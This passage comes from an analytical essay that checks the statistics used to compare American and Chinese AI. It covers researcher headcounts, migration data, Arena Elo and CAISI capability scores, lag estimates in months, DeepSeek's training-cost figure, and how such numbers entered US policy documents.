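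Element AI, a Montreal startup, produced several totals. The first, "fewer than 10,000", came from a search for people who had been active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. In 2018 the company searched LinkedIn for people whose profiles listed a PhD, programming skills and terms such as "deep learning", and found 22,064, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. A narrower search, meant to exclude people who used AI as a buzzword, found 6,138. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reports that dropping a condition on the date of the PhD raised the total to as many as 90,000.

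The two accounts disagree about that condition. BetaKit says candidates needed a PhD from 2015 or earlier, and IndustryWeek says from 2015 or later. IndustryWeek's version fits the numbers better. If the search had already included everyone who graduated by 2015, dropping the condition would have added only the next two years or so of graduates, and they could hardly outnumber all earlier graduates by three to one. So the 22,000 "PhD-educated researchers" in many news stories were probably just the recent graduates.

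IndustryWeek also pointed out that Element AI had a commercial reason to make talent look scarce, because it sold AI services to companies that couldn't hire their own experts. Element AI's chief executive said the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

Tsinghua University's 2018 report, which also gave the 70 percent funding share, counted 18,232 AI researchers in China. Deng, in the South China Morning Post, puts this at 8.9 percent of the world total, compared with 13.9 percent for the United States. Those shares imply about 205,000 researchers worldwide and 28,500 in the United States. China had a fifth as many of the most accomplished researchers as the United States, a much wider gap.

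Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company whose software extracts facts from web pages, later found 720,325 people with machine-learning skills, 221,592 of them in the United States, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. For its 2019 report, Element AI counted 22,400 people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2018. BestHub's *Where Are the World’s AI Experts?* gives the number of conferences as 21 and reports that 46 percent of the authors worked for American employers and just over 11 percent for Chinese ones.

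| Compiler | People included | Source | World | United States | China | Americans per Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2017 | Technical AI staff | Its own members | 1,900,000 | 850,000 | 50,000 | 17 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | People with machine-learning skills | Web pages | 720,000 | 222,000 | | |
| Tencent, 2017 | Workers and students | Unexplained | 300,000 | | | |
| Tsinghua, 2018 | People in AI research | Unexplained in press reports | 205,000 | 28,500 | 18,232 | 1.6 |
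| Element AI, 2018 | PhDs with AI skills | LinkedIn | 22,064 | 9,010 | 413 | 22 |
| Element AI, 2019 | Conference authors | Papers | 22,400 | 10,300 | 2,500 | 4 |

The American figure for Tsinghua and both national figures in the last row are calculated from shares. The 413 comes from FactorDaily (2018).

Every compiler who gave figures for both the United States and China put the United States ahead, by a factor of between 1.6 and 22. Much of this range comes from whether the count used LinkedIn. The two counts that used it gave China 2 to 3 percent of the world's researchers, while the two that didn't gave it 9 and 11 percent. Element AI tried both methods, and found 413 people in China with LinkedIn and about 2,500 without it a year later.

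Many engineers in China never joined LinkedIn. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* warned that the site covered less than 40 percent of the workforce in China and India. If AI staff in China joined at no more than that rate, the 50,000 on the site represented at least 125,000 people. China would have matched the American total only if fewer than 6 percent of its AI staff were members.

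Counts based on conference papers avoid this problem but leave out engineers who build products and never publish. Element AI conceded that its 2019 count might leave out private laboratories and independent researchers, according to TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. A count of inventors on AI patents would include too many people. Under the broad definition that made the electricity company State Grid a leading owner of AI patents, it would include grid engineers who don't consider themselves AI researchers.

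### First degrees and workplaces

Even with an agreed definition of a researcher, "Chinese researchers" could mean people born in China, people who studied there or people who work there. The choice makes a large difference to the total in LinkedIn's data. LinkedIn classed 7.9 percent of America's AI professionals, about 67,000 people, as ethnically Chinese, which was more than the number of AI professionals it found in China.

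The Global AI Talent Tracker distinguishes where AI researchers studied from where they work. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, built it from data on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The first version used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo recorded where each author had taken a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. It used the country of the first degree as a stand-in for origin, so a person born in Shanghai who took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American.

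MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with authors from the 2022 conference. The workplace figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan was one of the tracker's original authors.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
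| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The first row supports the claim that China produces the most top AI researchers, since only 20 percent of the 2019 authors earned their first degree in the United States. The other two rows support the claim that America employs the most. Both claims are true of the same group, because 56 percent of the 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees were working or studying at American institutions.

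The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) stated that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers". The tracker shows the reverse when it counts researchers by the country where they earned their first degree. The statement could still be right about doctorates, which many Chinese graduates earn at American universities.

More of China's graduates also seem to be staying. In 2019, 37 percent of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China. MacroPolo did not publish that percentage for 2022, but dividing the share of authors working in China by the share with Chinese first degrees gives a good approximation:

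$$\frac{11}{29} \approx 38\% \quad \text{(2019)}, \qquad \frac{28}{47} \approx 60\% \quad \text{(2022)}.$$

Sampling error is too small to explain these changes. In a simple random sample of 675 people, a share of 29 percent has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, and the share of researchers with a first degree from China rose by 18 points. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. An earlier analysis by MacroPolo put the number of China-educated NeurIPS authors working in the United States at 1,712, give or take 23 percent.

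The tracker's description of its sample is harder to defend. MacroPolo calls these authors the top 20 percent of AI talent because NeurIPS accepts roughly a fifth of submissions. But that rate applies to papers rather than researchers, and only to papers submitted to this one conference. The sample also leaves out researchers at companies that keep their work secret, which probably lowers the American share more than the Chinese one, as it does among the most cited papers.

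The conference also grew, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022, so a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer people. If the number of authors grew in proportion to the number of papers, the number working in the United States increased by about a third, while the number working in China increased nearly fivefold.

### Jensen Huang's half

In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, criticised new American limits on selling the company's H20 chips to China. Dao Insights quotes him as saying that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and that the United States would not hold them back. He named no source in that remark, but he or his staff probably based the number on MacroPolo's 47 percent, the closest published figure.

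If so, "Chinese" means that a researcher took a first degree in China. Only 28 percent of the authors in the tracker worked there. "The world's AI researchers" is also too broad, since the data cover authors at one conference in 2022. The Day After AI's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Highlights China’s Rapid Rise in Global AI Race* (2025) changed the claim by reporting that about half the world's AI researchers "are based in China".

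The difference affects Huang's argument because limits on chip sales to China restrict people who work in China, and many of the researchers in the half he cites work in America, where their employers can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford. The 28 percent is therefore the more relevant figure, though it was probably out of date by 2025. Huang's company, Nvidia, also stood to lose sales from the limits.

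Data from a single company, DeepSeek, better support his broader point. The Hoover Institution examined the researchers behind five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions.

### New counts that put different countries first

Digital Science, the company that owns the Dimensions database of research papers, published a study in July 2025 that put China far ahead. It counted 30,000 AI researchers in China, 20,000 in the European Union and 10,000 in the United States, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) told readers that China's total was "dwarfing" those of its nearest rivals. (China has exactly half of the 60,000, but the study came out two months after Huang's remark and the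 sum omits the rest of the world.)

A count based on publications tends to follow the number of publications, in which China already had a large lead. The tracker showed one and a half times as many authors working in the United States as in China in 2022, while Digital Science counted three times as many researchers in China as in the United States. Three years of Chinese growth may explain some of that reversal, but most of it must come from Digital Science counting researchers in general instead of only those at one selective conference.

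Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports 220,520 "authors and inventors" in the United States, 22 times Digital Science's figure. India follows with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The data come from Zeki, a London company that looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. Healthcare and bioinformatics is among the most common specialisations, so the count presumably includes many people who would call themselves biologists or doctors.

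Zeki's data exclude people in China, so the count can't rank the United States against China. One of the Index's chapter highlights nevertheless says that the United States is "still home to more AI talent than any other country", which may be true but doesn't follow from these data. ThePrint likewise wrote that India "was ranked second in the world", although it explained in the same sentence that Zeki tracks people outside China.

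The database has also changed size too fast to reflect real changes in the number of leading AI scientists. It held 140,000 people in February 2024 (Zeki Research, 2024) and about 800,000 in April 2025 (Zeki Data, 2025). The version behind the 2026 Index had 658,000. Zeki must have widened its search or its definition to add about 660,000 people in fourteen months.

### The 89 percent fall in migration

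According to the same chapter of the Index, 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers moved to the United States in 2025 than in 2017, and 80 percent fewer than a year earlier. But the data measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall by 89 percent even if arrivals stay the same, for example if 1,000 people arrive in each of two periods and departures rise from 764 to 974.

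Stanford gives the American net flow as 26.0 in 2025, after a peak of 324.6 in 2022. The percentages imply the other values:

$$\frac{26.0}{1-0.89} \approx 236 \quad \text{(2017)}, \qquad \frac{26.0}{1-0.80} = 130 \quad \text{(2024)}.$$

These figures are almost certainly people per month. Zeki smooths its data with a twelve-month moving average, and every country's figure for 2025 is a whole number of twelfths, as an average of twelve monthly counts would be. Multiplying by twelve gives each year's total.

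| Year | Net arrivals per month | Net arrivals in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 236 | 2,800 |
| 2022 | 325 | 3,900 |
| 2024 | 130 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | 26 | 312 |

The flow rose between 2017 and 2022 before it fell, so "since 2017" wrongly suggests eight years of decline. It has fallen 92 percent from its peak. Even in the peak year, net arrivals equaled less than 2 percent of the 220,520 people already in the country.

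The figure for 2025 is the least reliable. Stanford HAI explains in an appendix that people often update their career profiles late, and Zeki assumes they haven't moved until they do. The data therefore omit some recent arrivals and departures, which pushes the latest net flow towards zero. A moving average smooths the line but can't restore the missing moves. According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), Zeki reported in April 2025 that American arrivals and departures had reached "break even", but the Index still shows net arrivals of 26 a month for that year. The fall since 2022 is probably real, given its size, but the 80 percent drop in a single year may shrink as people update their profiles.

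The Next Web changed the claim again, writing that 80 percent of the decline since 2017 had come in the last year. In the Index's figures, the monthly flow fell by 210 over the whole period, and about half of that drop, 104, came in the last year.

Net flow doesn't distinguish between fewer arrivals and more departures. Sheehan and Zhuang provide some evidence on departures of Chinese researchers by tracing the 100 authors in the 2019 tracker who had taken a first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The share who stayed is close to the long-term rate of about 90 percent for Chinese researchers who take American doctorates.

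NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), a University of Virginia study, found instead that fewer researchers were staying in the United States after their training. Both findings can be true if the decline is mostly among recent graduates, since everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's group was already publishing at a leading conference in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang also suspect that the United States is becoming less able to attract new Chinese researchers, even as it keeps the established ones.

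A headcount counts each of the ten researchers who returned to China the same as anyone else. One of them is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its Kimi models and other open Chinese models.

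## The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Comparing finished models measures the gap more directly than counting money, papers, patents or people, but two institutions that did so in spring 2026 seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In April Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. On May 1 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the most capable models of the day. The results in DeepSeek's own technical report, from tests the company had picked, implied a lag of about two months.

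### Why 2.7 percent means nothing

The 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's operators turn the votes into ratings like the Elo scores of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI got 2.7 percent by dividing the 39-point difference by the lower rating.

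An Elo scale has no natural zero, so the result of that division is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would change no prediction about which model wins, but it would triple the percentage:

$$\frac{39}{1464} \approx 2.7\%, \qquad \frac{39}{1464-1000} = \frac{39}{464} \approx 8.4\%.$$

Only the difference has a meaning. If one model is $d$ points ahead of another, the standard Elo formula gives its chance of winning a vote:

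$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}, \qquad d = 39 \;\Rightarrow\; P \approx 56\%.$$

Leaving ties aside, users preferred the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

The same chapter of the AI Index describes a similar gap in nearly opposite terms. The best closed model led the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, by 49 points, and Stanford HAI wrote that this gap had "reopened". A lead of 49 points wins 57 percent of votes. (The chapter gives it as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 in another, apparently because someone divided by the higher rating the first time and the lower one the second.)

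Chinese models did catch up a long way on Arena. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins at least 85 percent of votes. But nearly all of the catching up had happened by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points. Over the following year, the American lead grew to 39 points. The Next Web (2026) made the change look tidier by comparing the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. Those older gaps are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly, so they are on a different scale.

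ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. The analysts seem to have used LiveBench, a set of tests with right and wrong answers. If so, their scale does have a zero, but the percentage still depends on how hard the questions are. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 50, the second is 17 percent behind. Adding 100 easy questions that both get right reduces the gap to 6 percent.

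### How CAISI gets from test scores to months

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. A statistician who knows which pupils answered which questions can estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the test tasks as questions. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

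$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), then converts the abilities to a scale like Elo's. It then finds the date when American models had the Chinese model's current ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

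GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI's report in May equated 200 points with a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task, and its later reports equate 400 points with a tenfold increase. The two rules differ slightly because of rounding:

$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5, \qquad 10^{460/400} \approx 14.1.$$

So GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were 12 to 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

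The results on individual benchmarks look much closer than that:

| Share of tasks solved | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
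| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

Even on the security puzzles, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are only about five times DeepSeek's, partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose DeepSeek's model has a 95 percent chance on half of the tasks and a 5 percent chance on the rest, so that it solves 50 percent overall. If GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times as high on every task, it would solve more than 99 percent of the easy half and 43 percent of the hard half, or 71 percent overall. Its overall odds would then be only 2.5 times as high.

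One number can't describe the ability of a model that matches GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but falls far behind it in security. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks that DeepSeek V4 Pro took, the three on which it did worst make up half the result, because security and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. The published margin of error, 28 points either way, doesn't account for this choice of weights. At the American rate of progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress.

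### Objections to private tests

DeepSeek's results were worst on tests that outsiders can't easily check. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it secret, and most of ARC-AGI-2's tasks aren't public either. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. That index showed a roughly constant gap between the countries, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

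CAISI argues for keeping test questions private because developers can train a model on public ones, deliberately or by accident, and private ones show whether the skill carries over. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out mistakes in the set-up. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation, so the US government doesn't control all of the tests that are unfavourable to DeepSeek.

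The best evidence against the charge of bias is a capability index from Epoch AI, a research group outside the government, which combines the results of many benchmarks by a similar statistical method. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5, which is eight and a half months older, 150. The government's evaluation matched the same two models. The disagreement with Artificial Analysis about the trend may also come from the scales. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, and two models near the top of such a scale can have similar scores despite a large difference in ability.

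A better objection is that CAISI changed its tests between reports. Ten weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a new model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from the previous December. That is a measured lag of six months, two months shorter than in spring. But CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest subjects, and added a benchmark for attacking web browsers that was never run on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the seven software, science and mathematics tests given to both Chinese models, their scores were within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was better at the security puzzles (39 percent to 32), so some of the gain is real, but it is impossible to say how much.

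In July CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. That is sensible for judging a threat, but the public can't use the American models in the form CAISI compared.

### Why users see a smaller gap than tests do

A 39-point lead on Arena and a 460-point lead on CAISI's scale are compatible. On both scales, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, but Arena has users choose between two models, while CAISI tests each model on tasks. The two leads also come from comparing different companies' models. In March 2026, DeepSeek's best model on Arena trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 79 points, so users preferred the American model 61 percent of the time.

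The larger reason is that most people ask questions that any good model can answer. Suppose that on 80 percent of prompts the two answers are equally good and the votes split evenly. The stronger model could then win 78 percent of the votes on the remaining, harder prompts and still have only a small lead overall:

$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.78 \approx 0.56.$$

Users also can't always tell a correct answer from a plausible one, and a company can tune a model to please them. Stanford HAI cites an analysis in which Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers could test private variants on Arena before choosing which to publish. Singh and colleagues also found that training on more Arena data improves a model's results there.

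Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how far user votes and test scores can diverge. It came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. Users preferred the Chinese model by about the same margin as they had preferred Claude over Dola-Seed in March. But Kimi K3 solved only 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. Users can judge web pages at a glance. For a company that wants a website, the vote is arguably the better guide, because building one doesn't require research mathematics.

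### Seven months on average

Epoch AI, which has the longest series of lag measurements, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum probably runs from GPT-4, in March 2023, to the first comparable Chinese models in spring 2024. The minimum fits the four months between OpenAI's first reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1. These figures cover the period to the end of 2025, before Kimi K3.

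After Kimi K3's release, many observers became convinced that the lag had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day and suggested that the eight-month lead "may have collapsed". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

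Axios compared one company's model on CAISI's tests with another company's model on Arena and other rankings. The change is much smaller on a single scale. Epoch AI scores Kimi K3 at 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. The blogger scaling01 used the same two models to calculate a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, was already only about five to six months behind on Epoch's scale when it came out in April. It scored slightly higher there than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the eight-month lag never applied to the best Chinese model on that scale.

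The Artificial Analysis index gives a much shorter lag. *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts the model at 57 points, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then seven weeks old. The blogger scaling01 notes that 58 percent of the index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, the areas where Chinese developers have improved fastest, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

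| Chinese model | Measure | Comparable American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen tests | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Epoch AI | o3-pro to GPT-5 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Epoch AI | GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
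| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI | GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |

The lags based on Epoch's scores are calculated from release dates, and their ranges only reflect the fact that no American model had exactly the same score. The scores themselves are uncertain too. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A model at the bottom of that interval would be seven to eight months behind, and a model at the top about three to four. So the lag may have shrunk between April and July, but these data can't establish it. (Another blogger, thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, observed that the model's preliminary score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.)

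The lag also varies by subject. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. It never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. According to The Decoder, the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. This is some of the better evidence that the lag has narrowed, since the same tester made both estimates, though it covers open models from every country.

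### The American releases of autumn 2026

When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index. American companies then released considerably stronger models. The November 11, 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, but Epoch AI's page about an older model, *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives the best score on the index as 173.

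The missing point is due to a revision. Epoch recalculates every score whenever it adds models or tests, so a score can change even if the model hasn't. Claude Opus 4.5 has 152 points on that page and had 150 in Epoch's table in August. Revisions of this size can noticeably change a gap measured in points, but they have less effect on a lag measured in months. Between two versions of the index, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5, while GPT-5 stayed at 150 because Epoch fixes its score there to define the scale. In both versions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between the same two American models from spring 2025.

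Allowing for a couple of points of revision, Kimi K3 was about 16 points behind the frontier in November, three times as far as in July. Its lag in time had less than doubled, to between eight and nine months. That growth was automatic, because a released model falls another month behind every month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, likewise warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

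Moonshot has since released a successor. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the new model had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, as measured by the Progress Index. The headline drew on this result, but the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

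### A constant lag and a growing gap

A lag in months is easier to understand than a difference in Elo points, and it survives rescaling. Its weakness is that a month of progress isn't a fixed amount. If the frontier gains $r$ points a year and the follower stays $L$ months behind on the same path, the gap in ability is

$$\text{gap} = r \times \frac{L}{12}.$$

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A seven-month lag equals a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8.2 at the faster one, so the gap between American and Chinese models can more than double even if the lag stays the same. The frontier did accelerate, by 90 percent according to Epoch AI, which dates the change to April 2024.

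When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that 5 points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 points would roughly mean that the leader can handle tasks 1.6 times as long, a gap of 8.2 points tasks three times as long, and November's gap of 16 points tasks nine times as long. The relationship may have changed since the index was launched.

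The usual lag also measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Estimating how long an American lead will last requires the time until the follower reaches the leader's present ability. In July scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but not released to the general public. If their trend continued, Chinese models would match it around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The same blogger, using the same index, put the usual lag at about five months.

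Neither measure includes models that companies have not released. Both also share the weaknesses of benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers tune open-weight models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### The $5.6 million model

The most influential number about a Chinese model was the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had apparently spent to nearly match OpenAI. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value as investors reacted to the news. Stanford HAI puts the temporary fall in major American technology stocks at more than $1 trillion.

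The figure came from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a month earlier, and described V3, the model from which the company then built R1. DeepSeek counted the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
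| Final adjustment | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The calculation is credible. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Over 2.8 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at the standard precision for training, which good engineers could achieve.

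DeepSeek also said that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, methods and data. It leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips as well. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips used in the main run would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure, and DeepSeek owned many more. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history.

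Many news reports then gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, although the figure covered only V3. This error was small, because the further training that produced R1 cost $294,000, according to a figure DeepSeek published in September 2025. The more serious mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with American companies' total spending. Microsoft, for example, planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year, about 14,000 times the $5.6 million. But that money was for buildings and chips that would be used for years to train many models and serve millions of customers.

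The right comparison for V3's cost is the cost of another final training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, perhaps four to nine times as much as V3. Amodei was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China and had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but Epoch AI's estimates of training computation show a similar gap. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about six times as many operations as training V3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about eight times as many, though it calls the Claude estimate speculative. GPT-4 was also almost two years older than V3, and developers had found cheaper ways to train models in the meantime.

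## How figures reached policy documents and what became of the corrections

In September 2018 Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, presented figures for all of China's research spending as evidence of its spending on AI. They led the House subcommittee on information technology, which had been holding hearings on AI since February. In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) printed a chart that they said "shows China's rapidly growing investment in AI". The footnotes on that page lead to two publications of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Both publications cover research and development of every kind.

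The text around the chart has a second error, which makes China's growth look smaller. Hurd and Kelly wrote that Chinese research funding had risen 200 percent between 2000 and 2015, which would be a tripling. The board had reported average growth of 18 percent a year, and over fifteen years that compounds to

$$1.18^{15} \approx 12,$$

a twelvefold rise. Authors who wanted to exaggerate would hardly have thrown away more than four-fifths of the increase, so carelessness is the likelier explanation for both mistakes.

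Hurd and Kelly also repeated the board's forecast that China would pass the United States in research spending by the end of 2018 if trends continued. China was still behind in 2019, when it spent $526 billion and the United States spent $656 billion, according to later figures from the National Science Foundation.

### From a footnote to a headline

Journalists turned the paper's forecast about total research budgets into a more specific one about AI. Roll Call ran the headline *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018) three months before that date. The Next Web (2018) warned that China would overtake America in "AI R&D spending this year". Government Technology's *China Could Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence, Lawmakers Warn* also put AI in its headline, but the article correctly gave the same numbers as research investment in general.

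Hurd and Kelly had given the paper to Axios before its release. Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018) described the United States and China as racing each other for AI's "economic and military rewards". The next day Hurd chaired a hearing titled *Countering China* (House Subcommittee on Information Technology, 2018).

The paper's main recommendation was more federal money for research. It quoted two witnesses on funding, Ian Buck of Nvidia, who called American government research "relatively flat" while other governments raised theirs, and Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, who said federal funding was falling behind the industrialised world. Nvidia and Intel sell the processors that researchers use to run AI programs, which is a reason to check what the two men said but not to dismiss it. Neither man had confused AI with research as a whole.

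Hurd and Kelly's case for more funding didn't depend on the chart. They also argued that AI would matter for cybersecurity and economic growth, and that authoritarian governments would be less careful with autonomous weapons. They wanted agencies that make consequential decisions with AI to keep the algorithms open to inspection, and they didn't use Chinese competition to argue against oversight.

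### Jeffrey Ding before the China commission

In June 2019 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, invited Jeffrey Ding to testify. Ding, who thought Americans were overrating Chinese AI, worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. His testimony, which CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI* summarises, began by breaking down what he called the "fuzzy concept" of national AI capabilities.

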